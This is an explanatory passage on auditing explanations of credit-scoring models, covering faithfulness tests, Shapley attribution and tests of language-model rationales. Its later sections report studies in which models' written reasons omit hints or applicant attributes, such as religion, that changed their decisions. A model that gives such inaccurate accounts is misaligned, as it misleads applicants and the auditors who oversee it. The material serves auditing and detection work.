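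Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic tests of explanations, sorted the tests into 41 groups, and concluded that the field has no agreed standard. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation tools. Eight had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it, and 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

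### Three tests and their formulas

In three common tests, the auditor changes the applicant's inputs and observes the model's score. Let x be the applicant's inputs and s(x) the score, where a higher score favours the decision being explained. For a refusal, s can be the estimated risk of default. The model needs a value in every field, so the auditor "removes" an input by replacing its value with that of a reference applicant.

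The applicant in the earlier example had an estimated risk of 16%, and the attribution gave a number for each of three inputs. The reference applicant has average values and a risk of 8%.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, proposed a test for such numbers. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the changes in score that the attribution predicts and the changes that occur:

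infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attribution numbers, I is a change to the inputs, and φ·I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts for that change. The auditor chooses which changes to try. If each change sets one input to the reference value, the predicted drop is that input's attribution number.

| Input replaced | Predicted drop | New risk | Actual drop | Squared gap |
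|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 7 | 8% | 8 | 1 |
| Time in job | 2 | 13% | 3 | 1 |
| Repayment record | −1 | 17% | −1 | 0 |

The infidelity is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67, where a perfect match would give zero.

A refusal letter has no numbers to check, only a set of named factors R. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, devised two tests for that case:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

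comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A faithful set of factors should have low sufficiency, because those factors alone nearly reproduce the score, and high comprehensiveness, because the score falls sharply without them. The lender's letter names debts and time in job. Keeping only those two factors gives a risk of 17%, so sufficiency is −1. Removing both gives a risk of 7%, so comprehensiveness is 9. A letter naming time in job and repayment record would do far worse, with a sufficiency of 8 and a comprehensiveness of 2.

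DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness a topic "ripe for additional research". They designed these tests for text, where a researcher can delete words. With a loan application, the results also depend on whose values replace the removed ones.

### Why the use has to decide the test

The two letters above were easy to rank because both tests agreed, but Shanklin and colleagues show that tests can disagree. They constructed a model with four inputs and a score of 20, then compared three explanations of it on three tests. Each explanation did best on one test. The one with a perfect infidelity of zero did worst on the other two. Its sufficiency was 19, against 13 and 14 for the others (lower is better), and its comprehensiveness was 14, against 15 and 19 (higher is better).

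They sort eight published tests into three families, according to what each test takes the explanation to claim.

| Family | Claim under test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The numbers predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity |
| Dependence | Disturbing these factors would change the score | Comprehensiveness |
| Retained support and invariance | These factors are enough to support the score, or the others hardly matter | Sufficiency |

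Tests in the same family can also differ. One alternative to infidelity measures only the correlation between attribution totals and score changes. If a tool doubled all its attributions, the correlation would stay the same but the infidelity would rise.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests disagree because they check different assertions, so their results shouldn't be averaged as if they were imperfect measurements of one quantity. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but an explanation such as "debts; time in job" could mean that the refusal depended on those factors, or that they were enough to cause it. Measuring each assertion more carefully won't make the tests' results agree.

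There is no general ranking to settle the choice, so it has to depend on the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. A data scientist who wants to predict how the score will respond to new inputs needs numbers with low infidelity. Someone checking a credit file for errors needs to know which entries made a difference.

Under this argument, an operator can describe the use in whichever way suits its letters, so the auditor should settle the description before seeing any results.

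### How Shapley attribution works

Many lenders choose the factors to list in a refusal letter by Shapley attribution, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to refusals at the US bank Wells Fargo. The calculation starts from a reference applicant whom the lender would approve, switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order, and a factor's contribution is the average change it produces.

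For factor k among K factors, the contribution is

φₖ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! ÷ K!] × [s(S and k) − s(S)].

The sum runs over every group S of the other factors, where |S| is the number of factors in S and s(S) is the score when the factors in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The contributions always add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores.

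The attribution for the 16% applicant fits this formula. Switching debts first raises the risk by 6 points, and switching them after time in job raises it by 8, so their contribution is the average, 7. The infidelity was not zero because the attribution reported this average, while the test removed debts from the full application, where they added 8 points.

Eight factors give 256 combinations to score, and each additional factor doubles the number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes TreeSHAP, a faster method that gives exact values for models built from decision trees, like the lender's.

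### One applicant and two possible letters

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to show where Shapley attribution and the purpose of a refusal letter can part ways. It measures risk in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. Compared with the reference applicant, the refused applicant has four problems:

- a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use), which add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together
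- a delinquency, or seriously late payment, which adds 3
- several recent inquiries from other lenders, which add 2.5.

The total is 9.5. In half of all orders, credit history comes before utilisation and adds nothing, and utilisation then adds 4. In the other half, utilisation comes first and adds nothing, and credit history then adds 4. Averaged over all orders, each contributes 2, so a letter with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.

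With absent factors set to the reference applicant's values, the tests give these results:

| Factors in the letter | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 9.5 − 5.5 = 4 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 | 4 |

The Shapley letter names the pair with the best sufficiency. The letter naming utilisation and delinquency has the best comprehensiveness because correcting utilisation alone removes the whole joint effect. The letter naming credit history and delinquency ties with it.

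The difference could change the lender's decision. Suppose the reference applicant has log-odds of −5, a risk of 0.7%. If the refused applicant's delinquency and inquiries were both errors in the credit file, correcting them would leave log-odds of −1, a risk of 27%, and the lender would refuse again. If the errors were in utilisation and delinquency instead, correcting them would leave log-odds of −2.5, a risk of 7.6%, and the lender would approve. The Shapley letter gives the applicant no reason to check the utilisation figure.

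Comprehensiveness isn't the right test for every letter, however. Suppose instead that either a short history or high utilisation adds the 4 on its own, and having both adds nothing more. The Shapley contributions and the letter stay the same, but the test results swap.

| Factors in the letter | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 2.5 | 3 |

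Correcting utilisation now achieves nothing unless the credit history changes too. Shanklin and colleagues mention this kind of case as a reason not to rank factors by their individual effects, but they do not settle how a letter should treat joint effects. A lender could avoid part of the problem by giving the pair as a single reason, such as "high use of credit for a short credit history". The auditor can at least identify the letters where two factors interact strongly and report them separately.

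### Choosing the reference applicant

All these results would change with a different reference applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example from simulated credit data, in which an applicant has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53% of the available credit. When this applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, delinquency contributes most to the score gap. When the same applicant, scored by the same model, is compared with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and use 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit contributes most.

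Both answers are valid because each explains a different contrast. The refusal letter has to explain why the lender refused this person when it approved others, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. This choice also matches one of the example methods in the US rules on refusal letters. Comparing the applicant with an ideal customer would tend to highlight weaknesses that the lender routinely accepts.

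Nair and colleagues list several options. They say lenders commonly use the best or nearly best value of every input, but they consider the median more reasonable. Their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input. Another option is the nearest point at which the lender would approve the applicant. That point differs for each applicant, which makes it hard to explain to customers, and it changes when the lender re-estimates the model.

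An artificial reference can also create applicants who could not exist. If the auditor replaces someone's credit balance but leaves the limit and the utilisation unchanged, the three figures contradict one another. The training data contained no such record, so the model's score for it is weak evidence of how the model treats real people. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating balance, limit and utilisation as one block. For the lender, the auditor can replace income, debts and the ratio between them together.

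A reasonable reference group is a sample of 100 real applicants whom the lender approved at an estimated risk of 8% to just under 10%. The auditor calculates each factor's contribution against each of the 100 and averages the results, then repeats the calculation with average applicants as the reference. If 70 of 400 letters would name different factors under the second reference, the report should include that number.

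### When two tools disagree

Lenders and their auditors may use different attribution methods, which can rank the same inputs differently. LIME, a common alternative to Shapley attribution, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an application and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order.

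Much of this disagreement arises because the tools answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey suggest a check in four steps:

1. Make sure that both tools explain the same output and group the inputs in the same way.
2. Compare their reference values and how they handle absent inputs.
3. Measure how much of the difference is approximation error, by rerunning each tool with far more samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps don't account for it.

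Two tools that compute Shapley values for the same model can rank its inputs differently if one works in probabilities and the other in log-odds. A Shapley value is an average, and averages differ between the two scales. For example, log-odds of 0 and 4 average 2, but the matching probabilities of 50% and 98% average 74%, which is 1.05 in log-odds.

Absent inputs often cause problems at the second step. A tool can fill them in with values from the reference applicants, regardless of the other inputs, or with values typical of people who resemble the applicant in other respects. The two approaches give the same result when the inputs are independent of one another, which is rare in credit. Sarpong and Commey report that the first approach is currently recommended for tabular data, with the second as a supplement when inputs are structurally linked.

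### Stability under small changes

An applicant whose income is $3,010 a month should usually get the same reasons as an otherwise identical one with $3,000. Max-sensitivity, another measure from Yeh and colleagues, is the largest change in the attribution when the inputs move by no more than a distance r:

max-sensitivity = maximum of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared three attribution methods on 32 datasets. LIME was generally the most stable. In one group of accurate models, small changes to the inputs altered its attributions by 0.18 on average, compared with 1.36 for Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by sampling. A low average could hide much larger individual changes. Feature ablation replaces one input at a time and records the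 change in score. In another group, the average change in its attributions stayed below 0.9 for every model, but the largest single change was 72.6.

LIME was stable but scored low on faithfulness. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average faithfulness for cases that every model got right ranged from −0.08 to 0.28, depending on how accurate the models were. Kernel SHAP scored 0.28 to 0.57. Feature ablation scored 0.81 to 0.94, but Pereira and colleagues suspect this is because the test alters inputs in much the same way as the method does. On a second test, which removed inputs cumulatively in order of importance, the three methods scored about the same. An auditor should therefore avoid testing an attribution with the calculation that produced it.

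Stability alone does not show that an explanation is true of the model, because a letter that gave every applicant the same two reasons would be perfectly stable. An accurate explanation can also be unstable. The lender's model consists of decision trees, so its estimate can jump when an applicant passes twelve months in a job, and a faithful explanation should change at that point too. The auditor can allow for this by counting only the changes in reasons that occur when the estimate hardly changes.

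### Explaining a scrambled model

An explanation that describes a model should change when what the model has learned is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers, using maps that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the classifier. The researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, either all together or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also tested models trained on random labels. Some methods produced nearly the same map for a model that had learned nothing useful.

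Later accounts of the results differ. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) states that only two methods fully passed, while Sarpong and Commey report that six passed the random-weights test and two clearly failed. One possible reason is that the pictures and the numerical measures sometimes gave conflicting results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the task. A method that had failed the original test passed when it was tested on specially designed images. Sarpong and Commey list no results of this test for SHAP or LIME, the tools a lender is most likely to use.

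The auditor can run a version of the test on the lender's letters. The data team trains a second model of the same type on the same applicants, but with the repayment outcomes shuffled, and the letter software explains the second model's estimates for the 400 sampled cases. Eight inputs make 28 possible pairs, so if the software chose pairs at random, about 14 letters would name the same pair as before. If 300 do, the software is probably picking whichever inputs look bad for the applicant, regardless of how the model uses them. Passing this test rules out only that kind of failure, and the letters could still name the wrong inputs.

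### The trouble with a single trust score

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, August 2026) presents a protocol that combines such tests into one number. The protocol measures robustness, meaning how little the explanation changes when the inputs do, and fidelity, meaning whether the named inputs matter to the model. It averages the two into a Trust Score between 0 and 1. The paper applies the protocol to 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar, with 83 inputs.

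Measuring both properties on the same cases is sensible, but the fidelity formula appears to be upside down. For the k most important inputs, it is

fidelity = 1 − |s(x) − s(x with those inputs removed)| ÷ |s(x)|.

The fidelity formula gives 1 when removing the inputs leaves the prediction unchanged, but the paper takes a result near 1 to mean that removing them noticeably shifts the prediction. If the lender removes the two named inputs and the risk falls from 16% to 7%, fidelity is 1 − 9/16 = 0.44. If it removes two irrelevant inputs and the risk stays at 16%, fidelity is 1.

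On the paper's neural network, removing the three inputs that SHAP ranked highest changed the output by about 16%, while removing LIME's top three changed it by under 2%. SHAP had found inputs that mattered more, yet LIME got the higher Trust Score, 0.812 against 0.729. Subtracting the fidelity part from 1, so that a larger change in output raises the score, reverses the order, giving about 0.46 for SHAP and 0.43 for LIME.

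Even with a corrected formula, the score would still be an average, so an explanation that names the wrong inputs could score well by being very stable. The equal weights are only a default. Stability can't make up for a false reason in a refusal letter, so the auditor should set a separate pass mark for each property and publish the results side by side.

### A procedure for the lender's letters

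The auditor can now test the 400 sampled letters in five steps.

1. State the claim. Here it is: "These two inputs did most to raise the estimate, compared with applicants whom the lender only just approved."
2. Choose the test and the reference. Comprehensiveness fits a letter that should help people find errors, with the 100 narrowly approved applicants as the reference. Sufficiency and Shapley contributions serve as checks.
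3. Compare the letters with random ones. For each applicant, the auditor scores all 28 pairs of inputs and notes where the letter's pair ranks.
4. Set the threshold. The lender's criterion is 98%, or 392 of the 400 letters.
5. Report disagreement between the tests, with examples.

As with the other criteria, the auditor and the lender should agree on the first four steps in advance. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that people can adjust a test's settings until an explanation does well. The reference is one such setting, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that it can change which attribution method ranks as most faithful. Explanation tools can also be made to mislead, so the auditor should run an independent copy of the calculation as well as the lender's.

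Suppose these are the results:

| Test | Letters that pass | Expected from random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The letter names the two largest Shapley contributions | 380 (95%) | 14 |
| Its pair is among the best three of 28 for comprehensiveness | 352 (88%) | 43 |
| Its pair is among the best three of 28 for sufficiency | 372 (93%) | 43 |

The letters do far better than chance, so the software's output clearly depends on the model. They still miss the threshold on every test. On comprehensiveness, the test chosen in advance, 12% of letters fail, or about 3,600 a year.

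If 340 letters pass all three tests and 60 fail at least one, a person should read the 60. The 20 that fail the test of Shapley contributions probably result from errors in the letter software, which is supposed to name the inputs that raised the estimate most. Most of the other 40 may involve inputs that interact. If so, the lender has to decide what its letters should say before anyone can fix them.

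### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

Much of this work is necessary only because the model is hard to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models people can understand directly instead of trying to explain ones they can't. On this view, a separate explanation may misrepresent the model, and offering one encourages people to keep using models they can't check. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that for high-stakes decisions one should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and that most people never try to build one.

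In an additive model, each input adds its own amount to the score, without interacting with the others. An input's contribution is the difference between the amount it adds for the applicant and the amount it adds for the reference applicant. Comprehensiveness is the sum of the contributions that the refusal letter names, and sufficiency is the sum of the rest, so the pair of inputs that does best on one test also does best on the other. Shapley attribution gives the same contributions, and the dispute over utilisation and delinquency could not arise in such a model.

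For a linear model, the choice of reference can still change the order of the reasons, because Nair and colleagues' formula multiplies each input's weight by the difference between the two applicants' values for that input.

Critics, including Seth and Sankarapu, reply that simple models may be less accurate. Seth and Sankarapu also note that some models sold as interpretable by design later turned out to give unfaithful explanations, so the claim that a model is interpretable needs testing too. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but say that many modern models, including language models, have no known interpretable form.

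The lender's document reader will therefore stay hard to interpret, but its risk model might not. The data team can find out what a simpler risk model would cost by building one and testing it and the current model on the same past loans. Suppose that approving the same number of loans with the simpler, additive model would lead to 30 more defaults a year. Each default leaves the lender $5,000 worse off than a repaid loan would, so the simpler model would cost $150,000 a year. The lender can weigh that against the cost of testing and correcting its letters, and against the 3,600 people a year whose letters now fail the test. If the simpler model would lead to only a few more defaults, it is hard to see a case for keeping the more complex one.

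## Testing reasons written by language models

The lender can't replace its document reader with a simple additive model, but it can prompt it to give reasons. Suppose the document reader now attaches a note to each income figure, such as "Monthly income is $4,200, from the line 'Gross pay, 1–31 March'," which credit staff see beside the figure. The auditor has to find out whether these notes accurately describe how the document reader arrived at its figures.

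### A rationale is a separate output

A language model writes a rationale as it writes any other text, by producing likely word fragments one at a time. Nothing in that process forces the rationale to match the calculation behind the decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a simple case in which researchers traced the internal calculations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a remembered table of sums of about that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the table.

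Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can influence the answer because the model processes them as it continues, whereas a rationale written after the decision can't have influenced it. If a language model writes up a decision made by a scoring model, the language model had no part in that decision.

Pratama and Tseng built a credit system in which a small language model explains each risk estimate. They gave the model the four factors that mattered most to the estimate, marked each as raising or lowering the risk, and told it to write two or three sentences. In one case they audited, the model said three of the four factors raised the risk, when the attributions showed that they lowered it. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but the prompt had followed the usual advice, and Pratama and Tseng conclude that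 operators also have to check the text the model writes.

### Changing a fact the rationale relies on

If a model's stated reason affected its decision, changing the fact behind that reason should often change the decision. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this on small language models that anyone can download. Each model answered a question by choosing among several candidates with short profiles, for example by picking the film whose director died later. It then named something missing from the profile of a candidate it had rejected. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the question again. As a control, Rastogi also tested the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

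In the main run, with three models and 387 cases, the stated reasons had some influence. Among the cases where only one of the two sentences moved the choice to the edited candidate, that sentence was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The result did not clearly replicate with three other models, or when the original three chose among six candidates. Irrelevant sentences also had an effect. In the six-candidate run, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned.

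An auditor who runs this test without a control will overestimate how much the stated reason affected the decisions. If supplying the missing fact changes 30 decisions in 100 and adding an irrelevant sentence changes 12, only the difference of 18 is evidence for the stated reason. The auditor should also rerun the unedited cases because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model's answers and explanations can both vary between runs.

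### Changing a fact it never mentions

Roy and colleagues swapped names in their hiring audit to see whether decisions changed. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the detail they had changed. They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans.

A language model first reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, a language model then writes two versions of every application, one that strengthens the attribute and one that removes it, and the model under test decides both. Let a be the number of pairs in which it approves only the version with the attribute, b the number in which it approves only the version without it, and n the number of pairs. The effect on the approval rate is

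(a − b) ÷ n.

Arcuschin and colleagues report an unmentioned influence if chance is unlikely to explain the difference between a and b, and if the reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions. These are some of the results for loans:

| Model | Attribute | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | +6.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | +3.7 points |
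| Gemma 3 27B | Good English | +4.8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Female applicant | +1.7 points |

Over 2,500 applications, 3.7 points is a net gain of about 93 approvals. The applications in one pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither rationale cited religion as a factor, and someone who read only one of them would have had no reason to object.

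To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes. The method found 85% of the biases they had told the model to hide, and correctly set aside all of those the model stated openly. The method can only find attributes that a person or model has proposed for testing. The edits can also change more than they should, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason.

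An auditor may want a stricter rule on what counts as disclosure. The method counts a rationale as citing an applicant's background even when it dismisses the background as irrelevant to the loan, as Grok 4.1 Fast's rationales often did. If the decision still changes with the applicant's background, that rationale is false, and the auditor should count it as a failure.

### Keeping the quoted evidence, then removing it

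A rationale that quotes its evidence allows a more direct test. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, watch the messages that pass between machines in industrial plants and power systems. They turned each message into a short string of six fields, such as its direction, the type of command and the time since the previous message. The method has four steps:

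1. The model labels the message "normal" or "critical".
2. In a separate call, the same model receives the message and the fixed label, and copies out the fields that support it. It also suggests one change that would reverse the label.
3. The researchers give the classifier only the quoted fields, and then only the other fields.
4. They apply the suggested change and classify the message again.

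The second and third steps amount to the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, with a reversed label in place of a change in score.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the quoted fields | Label stayed the same in 95.64% of cases |
| Remove the quoted fields | Label reversed in 73.15% of cases |
| The same, for "critical" messages | Reversed in 95.27% |
| The same, for "normal" messages | Reversed in 44.19% |
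| Make the suggested change | Label reversed in 23.43% of cases |

The quoted fields were nearly always enough to support the label. They were also necessary for most "critical" labels, but more than half of the "normal" labels stayed the same without them, perhaps because a message with nothing alarming in it still looks normal.

The overall figure of 73.15% depends on the mix of cases. If c is the share of "critical" messages, then

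95.27c + 44.19(1 − c) = 73.15,

which gives c = 57%. In a plant where only 5% of messages were critical, the same model would score about 47%. An auditor should therefore report approvals and refusals separately. The low success rate of the suggested changes is a warning about counterfactual explanations too. A model that quotes the right evidence may still give bad advice on what would reverse its decision.

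The message has only six fields, so a rationale that quotes three of them has quoted half of it. The model's stated confidence fell by 0.084 on average when Kong and colleagues removed one quoted field and by 0.200 when they removed three, but some of that drop may have occurred simply because the model had less to read. They don't report the effect of removing the same number of unquoted fields, so an auditor should add that comparison.

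### Checking every stated fact

The simplest test is to compare the rationale with the file. The auditor splits each rationale into separate claims and, for each one, checks whether the fact cited is in the file, whether any amount given is correct, and whether the fact affected the decision in the direction stated. Kong and colleagues automated part of this by requiring exact quotations, and every quotation in their results matched the message.

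Without such a requirement, errors can be common. In Rastogi's study, about 32% of the specific complaints that something was missing from a profile were false. Models do better when they explain decisions made by written rules, where an auditor can work out the true reasons exactly. Arunkumar V gave 20 models the rules, the request and the refusal. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the explanations included a reason that had applied.

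The auditor should count the rationales that contain at least one false claim, since each reader receives a whole rationale. If 95% of claims are true, errors are independent and each rationale makes four claims, then about 19% of readers (1 − 0.95⁴) receive at least one false claim. A rationale can pass this test by citing true facts that had no effect on the decision, so the auditor still needs the other tests.

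### How often models disclose what influenced them

Researchers usually test a model's written reasons by planting a hint in the input and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in their example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%, and never mentioned it in their explanations. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted or reworded the written reasoning of Claude models. The effect on the answers varied widely between tasks, so on some tasks the reasoning had little effect on the result.

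Models trained to reason at length did better, but their written reasoning still usually left out hints that had changed their answers. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to questions, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

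*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted it better than its size did. The overall rate also depended on how the answers were classified, with three methods giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same answers.

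They cover everything the model wrote, including working that users may never see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined the working and the final answer separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where words related to the hint appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working and answer | 32.4% |
| Working only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

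The search for words such as "professor" or "leaked" was crude, because a text can mention a professor without disclosing that the professor's opinion influenced the answer. Even so, the gap between the workings and the final answers is large. For GPT-OSS-120B, such words appeared in 93% of the workings but in none of 819 final answers. An operator that keeps only the final rationale discards much of the evidence, so the auditor should also ask for the workings.

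The lender's reader gets its information from documents, and influence from that direction may be harder to see. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as political views. The clue was either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had returned, with the same wording. Undisclosed influence is the share of answers that follow the preference without a stated decision to do so:

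undisclosed influence = share that follow it × (1 − share of those that state the decision).

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those state the decision, undisclosed influence is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. In all 15 models, undisclosed influence was higher for material from tools than for users' messages, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling models to name their sources narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed influence from users' messages rose. An auditor therefore can't assume that a better prompt will solve the problem.

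These 2026 rates come from open-weight models. The newest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may behave differently, so the auditor has to measure the model the operator uses.

### What written reasons are worth to an auditor

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought explains a decision only if it matches the computation that produced the decision. The answer must depend on each step, the steps must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound, but the model need not write out every internal calculation. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers that involved chains of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model reasoned. They would keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but would not accept them as explanations without further tests.

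Requiring a model's stated reasons to be sound seems odd in an audit, because the auditor wants an accurate record of the model's reasoning even when that reasoning is bad.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, start from how people hold one another to account. A court or regulator can't observe what went on in someone's head, so it judges the explanation they offer. Nguyen and colleagues would treat a model's rationale the same way, as "accountable testimony", even if the model made it up after the decision. Because the model is not a person and can't bear responsibility, they spread that responsibility across the choices of training data, fine-tuning and prompts. On this view, an operator that chose the prompt and put the model to use has to answer for the reasons the model gives.

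In one experiment, researchers trained models on self-interested rules of behaviour and gave them dilemmas, such as whether to reveal favouritism in an appointment. After this training, readers classed 85% of Llama 3.2 11B's rationales as self-interested, whereas the untrained version mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. The rationales therefore revealed a change in training, although each figure comes from only about 20 responses. But a prompt that stressed honesty and fairness made every version of this model appeal to moral principles. An operator could use such a prompt to make the model's reasons look better, so the auditor should keep the prompt with the rationales.

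There is some evidence that a model's written reasons are informative about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a second model predicted the first model's answers to related questions better when it could read the first model's explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. The working for a hard calculation would therefore be more likely to be faithful than a note about a number on a payslip.

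The disagreement is partly about what the auditor needs to establish. To find out whether religion affected a loan decision, the auditor needs to know what caused the decision, and Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning left that out. Someone contesting a refusal can use a written reason whether or not it was the cause. If the lender tells one applicant that a debt ratio is too high and approves another with the same ratio, it needs to explain the difference. But American creditors must give the reasons they actually used, so a plausible reason is not enough for a refusal letter. The auditor should hold the lender to its stated reasons, and test them before relying on them.

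### Looking inside the model

Changing the inputs won't expose every false rationale. If a model reaches the right answer by a shortcut and then writes coherent steps, Barez and colleagues think the shortcut can be detected only by examining the model's internals. Internal evidence can also show the order in which the model worked. In one case they describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The written steps looked like a normal derivation, but the internal trace indicated that the model had started from 4 and picked an intermediate value that would lead to it.

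Researchers are trying to automate these tests. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present VERITAS, a tool that translates a model's internal state into words at each step of its writing. It tracks how ideas emerge, move between the model's layers and reach the text. A trained classifier then uses these patterns to detect unfaithful reasoning. They report that the method carries over to other datasets and types of model.

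Training such a classifier requires examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so the labels must come from some other test and will include that test's errors. For now, a warning from the classifier is a good reason to examine a case but weak grounds for a finding. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which the lender's supplier is unlikely to give.

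### Testing the document reader

For the other tests, the auditor only needs to be able to submit documents. The auditor should first check that asking for notes doesn't make the figures less accurate, because *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that asking a model to explain itself can have this effect. Suppose the reader gets the income right on 985 of the 1,000 hand-read payslips without notes and on 970 with them. Across 100,000 applications a year, the notes would cause about 1,500 more wrong incomes, and the lender might do better without them.

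If accuracy holds up, the auditor runs the tests on 400 payslips, with results that might look like this:

| Test | Expected result | Payslips with that result |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the payslip again | Same income | 394 |
| Change the amount on the quoted line | Income changes to match | 388 |
| Change an unquoted line, such as the payroll number | Same income | 393 |
| Change the employee's name | Same income | 391 |
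| Keep only the quoted line | Same income | 380 |
| Remove only the quoted line | No income found | 312 |
| Compare the note with the payslip | Quotation and amount both match | 396 |

Changing the name altered nine of the 400 incomes, but resubmitting the same payslips altered six, so the name made little or no difference. A test of this size could still miss a small effect. Even if a new name had altered none of the 400 incomes, the true rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/400) = 0.75%, or about 750 applications a year.

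In the removal test, the reader still returned an income in 88 cases after the auditor had removed the line it came from. The auditor read all 88 and found that in 60, the reader had sensibly calculated the income from the year-to-date total. In the other 28, the reader had invented an income that appeared nowhere on the payslip. The earlier search for repeated incomes would have missed this fault, because invented incomes vary and the script fills in $3,150 only when the income is blank.

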